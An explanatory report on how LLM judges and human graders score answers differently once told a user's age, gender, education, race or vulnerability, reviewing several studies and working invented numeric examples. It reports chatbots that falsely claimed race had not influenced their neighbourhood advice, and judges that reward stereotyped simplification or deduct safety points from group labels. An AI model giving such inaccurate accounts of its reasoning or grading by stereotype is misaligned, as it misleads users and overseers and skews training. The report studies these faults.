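# Stereotyped scoring when graders know a user's age, gender, nationality, education or politics

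## What stereotyped scoring is, and how it differs from fitting an answer to a person

Stereotyped scoring is a fault in the grading of AI answers. It occurs when a grader learns which group the user who asked the question belongs to (pensioners, say, or people without a degree) and gives an answer whose level, tone or content fits a stereotype of that group more credit than people in the group would. The grader may be a person or a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Few studies measure this fault directly, and most of the evidence comes from tasks that only resemble it, so the definitions need care.

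When a language model does the grading, researchers call it a judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process with the formula $E \leftarrow P(x \oplus C)$. Here $x$ is the thing being evaluated, $C$ is its context (usually instructions, sometimes earlier conversation), $\oplus$ joins them into one prompt, $P$ is the language model, and $E$ is the verdict. The verdict may be a score, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or a choice between two answers, with or without the option of a tie. A description of the user goes into $C$. If adding it changes the verdict by more than the judge's normal variation, the description caused the change, because the question and answer stayed the same.

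Developers average such verdicts to compare models, for instance by the share of head-to-head contests each one wins. They also use the verdicts in training. A reward model learns to score answers, and another model then learns to write answers that score well. A skew in the verdicts makes a ranking inaccurate, and in training it can also affect the finished product. If a judge reliably scores baby talk higher when the user is a pensioner, training on its scores will push a model towards talking that way to pensioners.

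Knowing who asked a question can help a grader judge the answer. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness is fine for many people but unacceptable for some with a health condition, and a grader who knows nothing about the asker can't tell which case applies. The researchers had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five well-known test sets, and it labeled about 76% as open-ended and about 19% as depending on opinion or personal values. Graders also agreed with each other more often when they saw some context.

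### Four tasks that look alike

Studies in this area mix up four different jobs, and a result about one of them often travels under the name of another.

A grader scoring an answer for a described user sees a question, an answer and a note about who asked, and must judge how well the answer serves that person. Strictly speaking, stereotyped scoring is a fault in this kind of grading.

A model asked to judge as a member of a group is role-playing. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) play, for example, a woman or a person with a graduate degree, and rate how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. They compared the ratings with those of real annotators from the same groups. A grader assigned a persona could be bad at impersonating the person and still be good at judging what would serve them,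 much as a doctor can judge a leaflet for a patient without pretending to be the patient.

In education, the model is often grading the user's own work. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test in which the researcher Warr had ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, score identical pieces of student writing paired with different descriptions of the student. The scores were lower when the description mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. Identical essays should get the same score, whoever wrote them. Grading how well an answer suits a particular person has no such simple standard, because the same answer can serve one person better than another.

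In another task, the model gets a user's profile and writes an answer for that user. Most of the vivid examples come from this task. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) objects, with some justification, that the most extensive study of demographic bias in education looked at how models explain things to different students and left open how they would grade those students' work.

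A model that writes in a stereotyped way may also score answers that way. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that models which more often mention the user's attributes in an answer ("Given your interest in machine learning...") also give higher marks to answers that do so, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from five models and concerns mentioning attributes in general rather than stereotypes.

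*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a design that is easy to confuse with all of these. Its labels (male or female, educated or uneducated) describe the supposed author of each answer. If a judge gives an answer a lower score because its author is labeled uneducated, that shows prejudice about sources but doesn't reveal what the judge thinks uneducated readers need.

### Simplification, tone and substance

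A standard answer is one written without any knowledge of the user's group. A tailored answer differs from it in level, tone or content because the writer knew something about that group. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) give examples of both. They had four language models write comments on the same 600 eighth-grade essays, changing only a sentence that described the student. The models were writing feedback on the user's own work, so the examples illustrate tailoring but are not evidence of how a judge would score it.

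Simplification lowers the level of the answer. When the prompt mentioned a learning disability, the comments used plainer words and urged the student to break up long sentences. A change of tone alters how the answer addresses the reader. A student described as female got comments such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while comments for a student described as male focused more on evidence and clarity. A change of substance changes the content. For a student described as Hispanic, the models wrote more about correct English and less about claims, evidence and counterarguments.

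None of these is wrong in itself. Warning a person with high blood pressure about coffee is a change of substance, and it's right. It is also useful to distinguish the kinds because they have different effects. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) surveys research on the slow, sing-song speech, full of "sweetie" and "we", that many people adopt with the old. Shorter and simpler sentences can help an older listener follow instructions. Exaggerated intonation contributes far more to the sense of being patronised, and García argues that when it accompanies simple sentences, listeners start to take the simplicity as a judgement of their competence too. An experiment whose tailored answer is both shorter and more affectionate therefore can't show which of the two changes the grader rewarded.

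### A label is not a request

A user who writes "please avoid technical terms" above a question has stated a need, and a grader who then rewards plain wording is checking whether the answer followed an instruction. If the user instead writes "I left school at 16", the grader has only a group label, and rewarding plain wording means guessing what the user needs. The guess may be right on average, but someone who left school at 16 and has kept bees for forty years does not need a beginner's explanation of bees.

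Malaviya's team drew roughly this line when they classified the context a query can lack. Their user attributes include age group, gender identity, cultural background and political views, while the scope of the query includes length, format, tone and level of detail. They also count expertise as a user attribute, but a user who writes "I am new to this subject" is directly telling the grader what the answer has to do, so that statement belongs with the stated needs. Hypertension is also hard to place, because it isn't a request, but it changes which advice about coffee is sound, and that judgment doesn't rely on a stereotype.

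Models tend to treat more user attributes as relevant than people do. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, three human annotators each marked around 20% of user attributes as something that should affect the answer to a given prompt, while the models marked 40 to 60%. One small model, before further training, treated "the user is creative" as relevant to answering a simple factual question. Nursing research calls the human version of this habit overaccommodation, which *Attention to Elderspeak* describes as changing one's speech to suit perceived, and often inaccurate, stereotypes of what the listener can manage.

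### Measuring the excess

Write $d$ for a description of the user. The grader's tailoring preference under that description is

$$P(d) = \text{score}(\text{tailored} \mid d) - \text{score}(\text{standard} \mid d).$$

A positive $P(d)$ means that the grader prefers the tailored answer for this user. This alone is weak evidence, because the tailored answer may simply be better written, or the grader may favor anything that looks personal. *APM* (2026), for example, reports that telling a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any facts about the user, raised a judge's score for personalization by 369%.

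We can therefore compare two descriptions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, by keeping the question and both answers fixed and computing the contrast $P(d_1) - P(d_2)$. Any preference for tailoring that the grader has regardless of the user adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out, leaving the part that depends on the group.

Some of that part may be deserved. To find out how much, ask people who fit $d_1$ to rate the same two answers for themselves, do likewise with people who fit $d_2$, and compute the same contrast from their ratings. With $g$ for the grader and $u$ for the users,

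$$\text{excess} = [P_g(d_1) - P_g(d_2)] - [P_u(d_1) - P_u(d_2)].$$

A positive excess, in the direction of the stereotype, is stereotyped scoring.

Here is an invented example. The tailored answer is a simplified one, $d_1$ is a less educated user and $d_2$ is a graduate.

| Who gives the scores | Tailored | Standard | Tailoring preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader, for a less educated user | 8 | 6 | +2 |
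| Grader, for a graduate | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Less educated users themselves | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Graduates themselves | 5.5 | 8 | −2.5 |

The grader's contrast is 2 − (−3) = 5. The users' contrast is −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. The excess is 3.

Graduates dislike the simplified answer much more than less educated users do, so the 2-point contrast among users is not an error when a grader reflects it. Users' preferences don't support the other 3 points of the grader's contrast. Most of that excess comes from the scores for less educated users, who slightly prefer the standard answer. The grader scores the simplified answer higher for them, an error of 2.5 points. For graduates it is off by only half a point (−3, against their own −2.5).

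A cue that lowers every score equally is a different fault, and the measure is designed to exclude it. Suppose the grader takes a point off every answer when the user is less educated, so that the 8 and 6 become 7 and 5. The tailoring preference is still 2 and the excess is still 3. This flat penalty could do harm, since it would make a system look worse at serving less educated users than it is, and it would be plain discrimination if the grader were marking students' own work. But it never changes which answer scores higher, so it gives a model no incentive to simplify, and removing it would not change the stereotyped part of the scoring.

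The subtraction assumes that graders and users use the scale in the same way, which they may not. If a grader spread its scores two and a half times as widely as people do, the users' contrast of 2 would become 5 without any stereotype. Stretching can't fully explain the invented example, because it would turn −0.5 into −1.25, never into +2, but a real study would have to check for it. A study could avoid the problem by having graders and users choose between the two answers, and defining $P(d)$ as how often the tailored one wins minus how often it loses. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that model and human judgments agree better on such choices than on scores.

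Another option is to divide instead of subtract. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them answer the survey's questions. They then computed "bias amplification", which is the distance between two groups in the model's answers divided by the distance between the same groups in people's answers. The analogous ratio for the invented example would be 5/2, or 2.5. Subtraction works better when two groups hardly differ, because the ratio can then become extremely large, and that is also when a stereotype is least justified.

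### Hard cases

Groups differ on average in some of the things that matter to an answer, and a definition of stereotyped scoring should let graders take those differences into account. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated blindness to group differences as the ideal, even though some questions have answers that depend on the group. For example, the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. In the invented example, a grader that ignored education would have a contrast of 0 and an excess of −2. That would be a failure to fit the answer to the person rather than stereotyping.

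Models may overlook warranted differences between groups more by default than from inability. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether group membership should matter to a question before answering it. This gave the best rate of recognising warranted differences in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four question sets. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about groups, so the method may not carry over to grading.

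Wide variation within a group causes more trouble. A small hospital study shows why it helps to ask a group what it prefers, and why the average answer can still be wrong for an individual. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed 45 patients, on average nearly 82 years old, two videos of the same nursing scene, one in neutral language and one in elderspeak. Forty preferred the neutral version and four had no preference. García notes that caregivers who use elderspeak generally hope to comfort, but a grader who favored it for that reason would have been wrong about almost everyone in the sample. (The study excluded patients with dementia, for whom García thinks some of the same features may help.) One patient preferred elderspeak because it felt comfortable and trusting, and a grader that matched the group's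 average exactly would be wrong about that person.

Averages can also hide differences within a group. For one text in the data that Occhipinti and colleagues use, four men and four women gave the same mean rating for offensiveness, but the men all chose points at or near the middle of the scale while the women's ratings spread out to both ends. Eight raters are too few to show anything about men and women in general, but averages can hide this kind of split in groups of any size. An excess of zero means that the grader's scores for the two groups differ no more than the groups' own average ratings do. The scores may still not suit individuals.

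Zhong and colleagues measured something close to this gap. For five of their seven models, adding a demographic profile brought the answers nearer to respondents' actual values on average. But the most accurate model's answers for 83% of respondents were closer to the centre of their group than the respondents' own answers were, when about 50% would be normal among people. The accuracy came partly from treating everyone as typical. A study can test fit to an individual only by using that person's own ratings, not by comparing group means.

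The last hard case is a user who prefers a false answer. Suppose members of some group give higher ratings to an answer that denies smoking causes cancer. A grader that followed their ratings would have an excess of zero even though it rewarded a false answer. For facts, then, the reference has to be correctness. The truth about smoking is the same for everybody, so the reference contrast is 0 and any contrast the grader shows is excess. The exceptions are questions whose correct answer depends on a fact about the user. For example, whether a traveller needs a visa depends on nationality, so a grader that knows the nationality should use it.

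*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which concerns models that listen to speech, evaluates facts and tailoring separately. Its judge checks factual answers against the known correct answer, and checks tailoring by age against the response preferences of children and of adults. But many real answers combine facts and tailoring. A simplified answer about a drug may be easier to read but leave out a warning, and readers who like it can't be expected to notice the omission. A clean experiment would vary the level or tone while holding the facts fixed, or vary the facts while holding the level and tone fixed. Questions of value are even harder, because neither correctness nor popularity settles them. Wang and colleagues ask only that whoever builds such a test state the values it assumes.

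### When nobody knows what the user wanted

All of this assumes that somebody has asked the users, but usually nobody has. Without their answers, stereotyping and welcome personalization can look identical. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes two lines of research that feed the same demographic cues to language models. Personalization research looks at how well the output adapts to the user, while bias audits look for disparities between groups. The same shift in output can count as a success in one and a harm in the other.

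Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, which studied how chatbots write answers and involved no grader. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 synthetic requests asking which universities to consider or which New York, Los Angeles or Chicago neighbourhoods to live in. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others signalled it through features of a dialect, a mention of something associated with a racial group (such as volunteering for a particular organisation), or an outright statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black". The researchers then used official statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group.

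Outright statements of race changed the recommendations a lot, except for White users. Things associated with a race changed them less but consistently, and dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes detectable. The researchers also asked each chatbot afterwards whether race had influenced its advice. When Black users asked GPT-4o about neighbourhoods, the recommended places averaged 36% Black residents where the chatbot said race had influenced its advice, 16% where it said race had not, and 12% where the request had given no sign of race. So the denials were often false. This is the study's firmest finding on stereotyping, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what users want.

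The 36% is harder to interpret. Kantharuban and colleagues reasonably take an outright statement of race as a sign that the user wants it to count, since people seldom write "keep in mind" about something they want ignored. On this view, a group label that the user volunteers is partly a request. A profile that a researcher pastes into a grader's instructions is not, because no user chose to mention it. This is one reason to be careful about applying chatbot results to graders.

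Where the user's wishes are unclear, the researchers see two imperfect options. A model can use what it has inferred about the user's race, and so steer people towards neighbourhoods by race in cities with a history of racial steering. Or it can ignore the inference and give its default advice. That default is not neutral either, because White users got much the same advice whether or not they disclosed their race, and only other users had to disclose theirs to get advice that reflected it. A grader with a user profile has to make the same choice each time it scores an answer.

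The study has data for the model's side of the subtraction but none for the users' side. It measures the make-up of the recommended places, and the requests were synthetic, so there were no users to ask. Some Black home-seekers would want a neighbourhood where a third of the residents are Black, and some would find the suggestion insulting. Without their ratings, no one can say how much of the rise from 12% to 36% came from stereotyping and how much from giving users what they wanted.

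## Grading with and without details about the user

Researchers can test how user details affect a grader by having the same answers graded twice, once without the details and once with them. The case for giving graders these details rests mainly on such comparisons. The evidence is decent, but most of it is about what users need, and very little is about the groups they belong to.

### More context, more agreement

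Malaviya and colleagues, who supplied the coffee question, started with 3,580 test queries and kept the 1,881 that three language models all labelled as needing more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions about the missing context, each with a choice of answers. A request for help with a first pumpkin pie, for example, might lead to questions about diet, number of servings and time available. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that together the answers described one plausible user. Crowdworkers who checked 154 of the queries rated about three-quarters of the questions as important and about 90% of the answer sets as realistic.

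The researchers compared three settings. In the blind setting, neither the models that wrote the answers nor the graders saw the context. In the grader-only setting, only the graders saw it. In the fully informed setting, both did. Three pairs of models competed, and graders picked a winner or declared a tie. People gave 2,700 judgments, three per example, and five model graders also judged each pair.

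Agreement here means the share of judgments that match the majority verdict. Among people, agreement was 66–71% in the blind setting, depending on the pair, and 71–75% in the grader-only setting. Among model graders, it rose from 64–73% to 75–81%.

These percentages overstate agreement, because a majority usually exists even when everyone guesses. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if they picked "tie" just as often. The human figures fall within that range in both settings. Only one of the six gains among people was statistically significant, counting those in the fully informed setting. Five models guessing at random would average 69%, or 56% with ties, so their informed agreement is clearly better than chance, but their blind agreement may not be for two of the three pairs. Some disagreement is natural because the researchers chose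 closely ranked models to compare, but the results are still a good argument for giving graders context, since blind verdicts on vague questions can be close to noise.

The informed graders also got different instructions. Blind model graders had to say which answer was better, while informed ones had to check whether each answer took account of each item of context, then choose the answer that took account of more items. Human graders likewise went through the items before giving an overall preference. Using a checklist tends to increase agreement between graders, regardless of what it contains.

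The same difference makes the finding on style harder to interpret. Graders explained their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about the surface of the answer (clarity, tone, length, formatting) and those about its content (correctness, relevance, fit to the context). The share of surface explanations was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when graders had context. But model graders with context were instructed to name the aspects of it that the winning answer handled better, which would have lowered the share somewhat regardless. Human graders' explanations shifted in the same direction, but these graders had just filled in the checklist.

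### A reversal that people did not share

Context also changed who won. These are the results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest:

| Setting | Model graders: GPT-4o / Gemini | Human graders: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39% / 53% | 40% / 49% |
| Grader-only | 54% / 46% | 41% / 51% |
| Fully informed | 68% / 32% | 53% / 33% |

In the fully informed setting the answers are different, so GPT-4o's 68% partly reflects its skill at using context. The grader-only setting isolates the effect of context on the grader. There, context turned Gemini's lead into a GPT-4o lead among model graders but had little effect on human graders. In both of the other pairs, context also changed the model graders' favorite but not the human graders', though in one of them the model graders' original favorite had led by only 0.3 points.

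Malaviya and colleagues suggest that models check the context item by item and so magnify small differences, while people call a tie when both answers are good enough. The share of ties among model graders did fall, from 8% to 0.3% for this pair. We can't tell which graders served the user better, because the "user" was just a list of replies that GPT-4o had chosen.

For stereotyped scoring, though, the main problem is that the researchers counted many kinds of detail as context. For a question about how antibiotics work, the context covers the user's background in biology, the purpose of the question and the level of detail wanted. For other questions, it can include age, gender or politics. The researchers report one gain for all of these details together, so the result can't show what a group label alone would have done. It would probably not have done much, since the examples they print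 are nearly all practical matters such as budget, diet and time.

Even the items they file under user attributes are often phrased as requests. Their sample question for gender identity is whether the answer should focus on health issues among people of a specific gender. For political views, it is whether the user is interested in the environmental perspective or the economic impact. Users who answer these questions state a need, whereas users who answer "What age group do you belong to?" give only a group label.

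### Whom the standard answer suits

A separate analysis is the closest the study comes to testing group labels. GPT-4o wrote standard answers to up to 1,000 queries for each of a dozen attributes. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer was, from 1 to 5, for every version of the user, such as children, teenagers, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors. The standard answers scored better for Western users, people on middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Malaviya and colleagues read this as a possible bias in what models write by default.

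A gap in scores between groups could just as well come from a bias in the rating. Suppose GPT-4o explains how to choose a phone in 300 clear words, and Gemini rates the answer 5 for young adults and 3 for seniors. The answer may fail seniors, or it may be fine and the lower score may reflect an assumption that seniors need something gentler. The ratings would look the same in either case, because a model judged what suits each group.

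The researchers collected human ratings for 75 queries, 25 for each of three attributes, and computed rank correlations with Gemini's ratings. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic context. The correlation for economic context is too weak to support a claim about income. The one for age is respectable, but the human raters were guessing too, because they rated each answer for every age group, not just their own. Most of the study's participants also came from the United States and Britain. So the 0.65 shows that Gemini's ratings resemble crowdworkers' guesses about the age groups. Malaviya and colleagues themselves say the conclusion needs stronger correlations.

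The researchers also had GPT-4o write a tailored answer for each version of the user, which Gemini rated for that user. Together with the ratings of the standard answers, these ratings would approximately give the tailoring preference. But they published only average ratings for the standard answers and the spread between groups for the tailored ones, so readers can't calculate it.

Graders can also agree more because they share a stereotype, so gains in agreement don't show that the grading is more accurate. For example, five model graders who know nothing about the user might split three to two between a plain answer about pension tax and a detailed one, but all choose the plain answer when told that the user is 78. Agreement would rise from 60% to 100%, but if most 78-year-olds who ask about pension tax want the detail, all five graders would be wrong. Models that learned from much the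 same text may share a stereotype more closely than people do, so the larger gain among model graders is not reassuring. Reporting the gain separately for stated needs and for group labels would at least show where it comes from.

### Safety scores for vulnerable users

A grader without details about the user could do the most damage on questions about health and money. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 general questions based on Reddit posts, such as how to lose weight without a gym. The questions included no personal details. OpenAI's o3 scored each answer's safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for users with particular profiles.

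The profiles came from crowdworkers in the United States with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. They invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, where high meant several risks at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Each profile had 14 entries, including income, debt, savings and health as well as age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level for each of eight topics.

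| Answers from | Blind | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For the most vulnerable users, the scores drop by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". Some of that drop came from the instructions, which allowed the informed judge to score one point lower for high-vulnerability users and one point higher for low-vulnerability users than its other findings implied. The blind judge had no such rule. The rule could account for as much as 2 points of the gap between the most and least vulnerable users, which is 2.3 to 2.6 points, but it is unknown how often the judge used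 it.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts from the user's profile to the question, so the answering model knew them too. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4. Even when the question included the five facts professionals thought most relevant, the average gap between blind and informed scores was still 0.7 to 1.4 points, roughly the size of the deduction the rule permits.

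No human confirmed any of these scores. Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples, and they say they had no expert ratings for comparison. The professionals wrote profiles but graded no answers. In the version for the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues report the same results and still say that expert validation is missing.

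Real conversations give the finding some support. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One model built a profile of each user from their earlier chats, covering demographics and lasting facts such as illnesses, habits and finances. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the conversations with and without the profile. Without it, the model rated 21 to 26% of conversations high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations previously rated safe were no longer rated safe. Fitness advice went from among the safest categories to among the riskiest when the profile included users' conditions.

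These facts came from the users, so they are better evidence than details about invented clients. The human check was still limited. One author read 100 conversations per country and found a concrete fault in each of the 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. This suggests that the judge's high-risk ratings are generally sound, but it doesn't show that the additional ones were due to a user's illness rather than age or sex.

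### A real risk or an assumption

A lower score for a vulnerable user reflects a real risk when someone can explain how a fact about that user could lead to harm. Kempermann and colleagues describe a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia and asks how to lose weight. The answer recommends that she weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat less than she burns, and it mentions disordered eating only in its last line. The danger follows from her medical history and would be the same for a boy or for a girl from a richer family.

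Their other case is a 42-year-old delivery driver with two children, an income of $18,000, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt, who asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer tells him to put the money in a savings account while he thinks, though a few lines later it also tells him to pay off expensive debt. The researchers point out that savings earn about 4% while the card charges more than 20%. Keeping $3,500 in savings instead of paying off the card would cost him, or anyone else with that debt, about $560 a year.

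Their second objection is that talk of Treasury bills and retirement accounts would overwhelm a man with low technical literacy, who might then put off paying the debt or turn to a predatory alternative. This is a guess about how he reads. The profile gives it some support by saying he avoids complex platforms, but nobody tested it on such a person. A judge who made the same guess from the man's high-school diploma alone would be close to stereotyped scoring.

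Both of these users are also African American. The researchers' account of the harm doesn't depend on that, but the judge was given this detail, and its instructions asked under "identity/cultural factors" what additional vulnerabilities or barriers the user faced, which presumes that there are some. For each of the eight topics, ten professionals ranked the 14 profile entries by relevance to safe advice, and ethnicity, religion and education never reached the top five. Kempermann and colleagues don't report scoring the answers again with those three entries deleted from every profile, which would be an easy test. If the scores rose, the judge had been deducting points for the labels, and if they didn't change, the drop came from the users' circumstances.

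A benchmark can also build the assumption into its correct verdicts. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs medical conditions and criminal records with requests that are harmless from most people but supposedly unsafe from a user with that condition or record. It reasonably counts it as unsafe to help a pregnant user buy alcohol. But it also counts it as unsafe to tell someone with an arson record how to start a fire quickly, which any camper might ask. A grader can match that verdict only by assuming that people with a record will offend again.

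### Judges that hardly move

On that benchmark, three versions of Llama Guard, a family of models that Meta trained to flag harmful content, flagged only 4 to 6% of the requests that were supposedly unsafe for the user. They flagged 17 to 20% of requests where the supposed danger was a crime, and at most 0.3% where it was to physical health. The comparison is rough, because many of the health requests were shopping instructions, which these models almost never flagged. The higher rate for crime is still concerning, because the evidence of risk was weakest there.

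Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that the verdicts of 13 judges, three of them safety specialists, were similarly hard to change. None of their experiments described a user. In one, explaining recent slang and events that the judges were unlikely to recognize raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations brought no consistent benefit on prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, where the judges could mostly interpret the regional terms already.

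In another experiment, the researchers changed the definition of safety, for example by declaring all mention of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on prompts in those four languages, but the judges changed only about 5%. Most judges could follow a nonsense rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. They also followed the altered definitions more than twice as well when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2. So the judges could apply new definitions, but tended not to when these conflicted with what they had learned about safety in training.

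Differences in procedure partly explain the apparent conflict between this result and the judge that took two points off once it saw a profile. Alloula and colleagues asked for a verdict with no reasoning. Kempermann and colleagues made their judge analyse the profile under six headings before scoring, and allowed it to deduct points. A rigid judge may need such instructions to take an eating disorder into account, but the same instructions may also lead it to treat a user's religion as relevant.

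The kind of context probably matters too. Alloula and colleagues found that judges used new information when their expectations were weak and ignored instructions that contradicted strong expectations. Neither a stereotype nor the idea that poor, ill and isolated people come to more harm contradicts what a model has learned. A judge might therefore accept "left school at 16" as a reason to prefer the simple answer about bees, but give little weight to the forty years of beekeeping in the next line. This is conjecture, since none of the 13 judges saw a user profile. A researcher could test it by adding the beekeeping to the profile and checking whether the detailed answer's score recovers.

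## Experiments that change only how a student is described

A label swap can show how one word, such as "female" or "immigrant", affects a grader, which a profile with 14 entries can't. The researcher keeps the question and the answers fixed, changes the group label and checks whether the verdict changes. Many of the relevant label swaps come from education, where the user is a student. In a few, the model picks an answer for the student, which is close to grading an answer for a user. More often, it comments on the student's own work or scores it.

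### Picking an explanation for a labelled student

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing stereotyped scoring directly. A model receives several ready-made explanations of one subject, at different levels and in random order, and picks the most suitable one for a student. The only information it gets about the student is a label such as "low-income" or "female". Its instructions are to choose based on its estimate of the student's abilities and experience, and to reply with a letter and no reasoning.

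Picking the best of several finished answers for a described user is a kind of grading. If a model picks the level-4 explanation for a "male" student and the simpler level-2 explanation for a "female" one, it has rewarded simplification because of a group label.

The researchers used 27 labels in six groups: race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin, and income. They added three reference labels, "beginner", "average" and "expert", to check whether the choices followed ability.

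The explanations came from five collections, which together covered more than 4,000 subjects. One was a video series by the magazine *WIRED*, in which an expert explains a subject such as origami at five levels, from child to fellow expert. Another was News In Levels, a site for learners of English with three versions of each news story. The easiest version of a story about a meteor shower has sentences like "They are beautiful", while the hardest describes particles entering the atmosphere "on parallel courses". GPT-4o wrote two more collections. The last consisted of competition mathematics problems with solutions, where harder problems don't necessarily use harder words.

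For each model and label, the researchers averaged the chosen levels over all subjects and called the result the mean choice value (MCV). They then compared each label with the others in its group:

$$Z(s) = \frac{\text{MCV}(s) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s$ is the label, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of MCV across all the labels in the group. Two bias scores summarize the group. Mean absolute bias is the average absolute value of $Z$, and maximum difference bias is the highest $Z$ minus the lowest.

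### Why the bias scores don't measure size

Suppose two models choose among five levels for students with three income labels. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Model A: MCV | Model B: MCV | $Z$, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 2.9 | 2.0 | −1.22 |
| Middle-income | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| High-income | 3.1 | 4.0 | +1.22 |

Model A hardly distinguishes between rich and poor students, while Model B gives rich students explanations two levels harder than those it gives poor students. Yet both models have a mean absolute bias of 0.82 and a maximum difference bias of 2.45, because dividing by $\sigma$ scales small and large spreads to the same size.

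With only two labels in a group, the $Z$ values are always −1 and +1, however small the gap between the labels. Mean absolute bias cannot exceed 1, whatever the group's size. It reflects how the labels are distributed, and is high when they sit near the two ends of their group's range and lower when most of them cluster in the middle. The number of labels also matters, since a larger group leaves more room for one label to lie far from the rest.

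This affects the study's best-known result. Averaged over the main models, income had the highest mean absolute bias, and income and disability had the highest maximum difference bias. Sex and race had the lowest scores. Because of the formula, we can't conclude from these scores that models adjust their choices more for a poor student than for a Black one. Readers who want to know the size of an effect need the raw means and spreads, which Weissburg and colleagues provide alongside their individual plots.

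The differences are real. A Friedman test, which checks whether labels keep the same order from one subject to the next, gave a p-value below 0.001 for every group except, occasionally, national origin. The researchers attributed those exceptions to the lack of a privileged label such as "citizen". But some of the tests used thousands of news stories, and with that much data even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

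Normalizing within a group can also hide a bias against the whole group. The national-origin labels often had the lowest raw average of the six groups, so models often chose easier explanations for these students as a group. The formula removes that difference because it first subtracts the group's average.

### The direction depends on the model and the task

On the news stories, GPT-4o chose easier versions for "female" students than for "male" ones, as a stereotype would predict. But it chose harder versions for "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students than for "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" ones, which is the opposite of the stereotype. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B mostly went against stereotypes in all six groups. This report doesn't count reversed stereotypes as stereotyped scoring, but students can still get explanations that are too hard for them as a result.

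The results for the reference labels raise doubt about what the models' choices mean. Many of the models gave "expert" and "high-income" students easier explanations than expected. When the researchers asked GPT-4o why, it replied that advanced students were best suited to "high-level" explanations, perhaps using "high-level" in the office sense of a broad overview. Whatever the reason, if a model can give an expert an easy text, then giving a disabled student a hard text isn't good evidence that it rates disabled students' ability highly.

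When the same models had to write an explanation instead of picking one, all three main models now followed the stereotype for disability, income and national origin. GPT-4o had picked harder texts for disabled students but wrote simpler ones for them. This makes it hard to infer how a model grades from how it writes. Zhang, Liu and August found a correlation of 0.90 between writing and grading, but it concerned whether an answer mentions the user's attributes and may not extend to difficulty.

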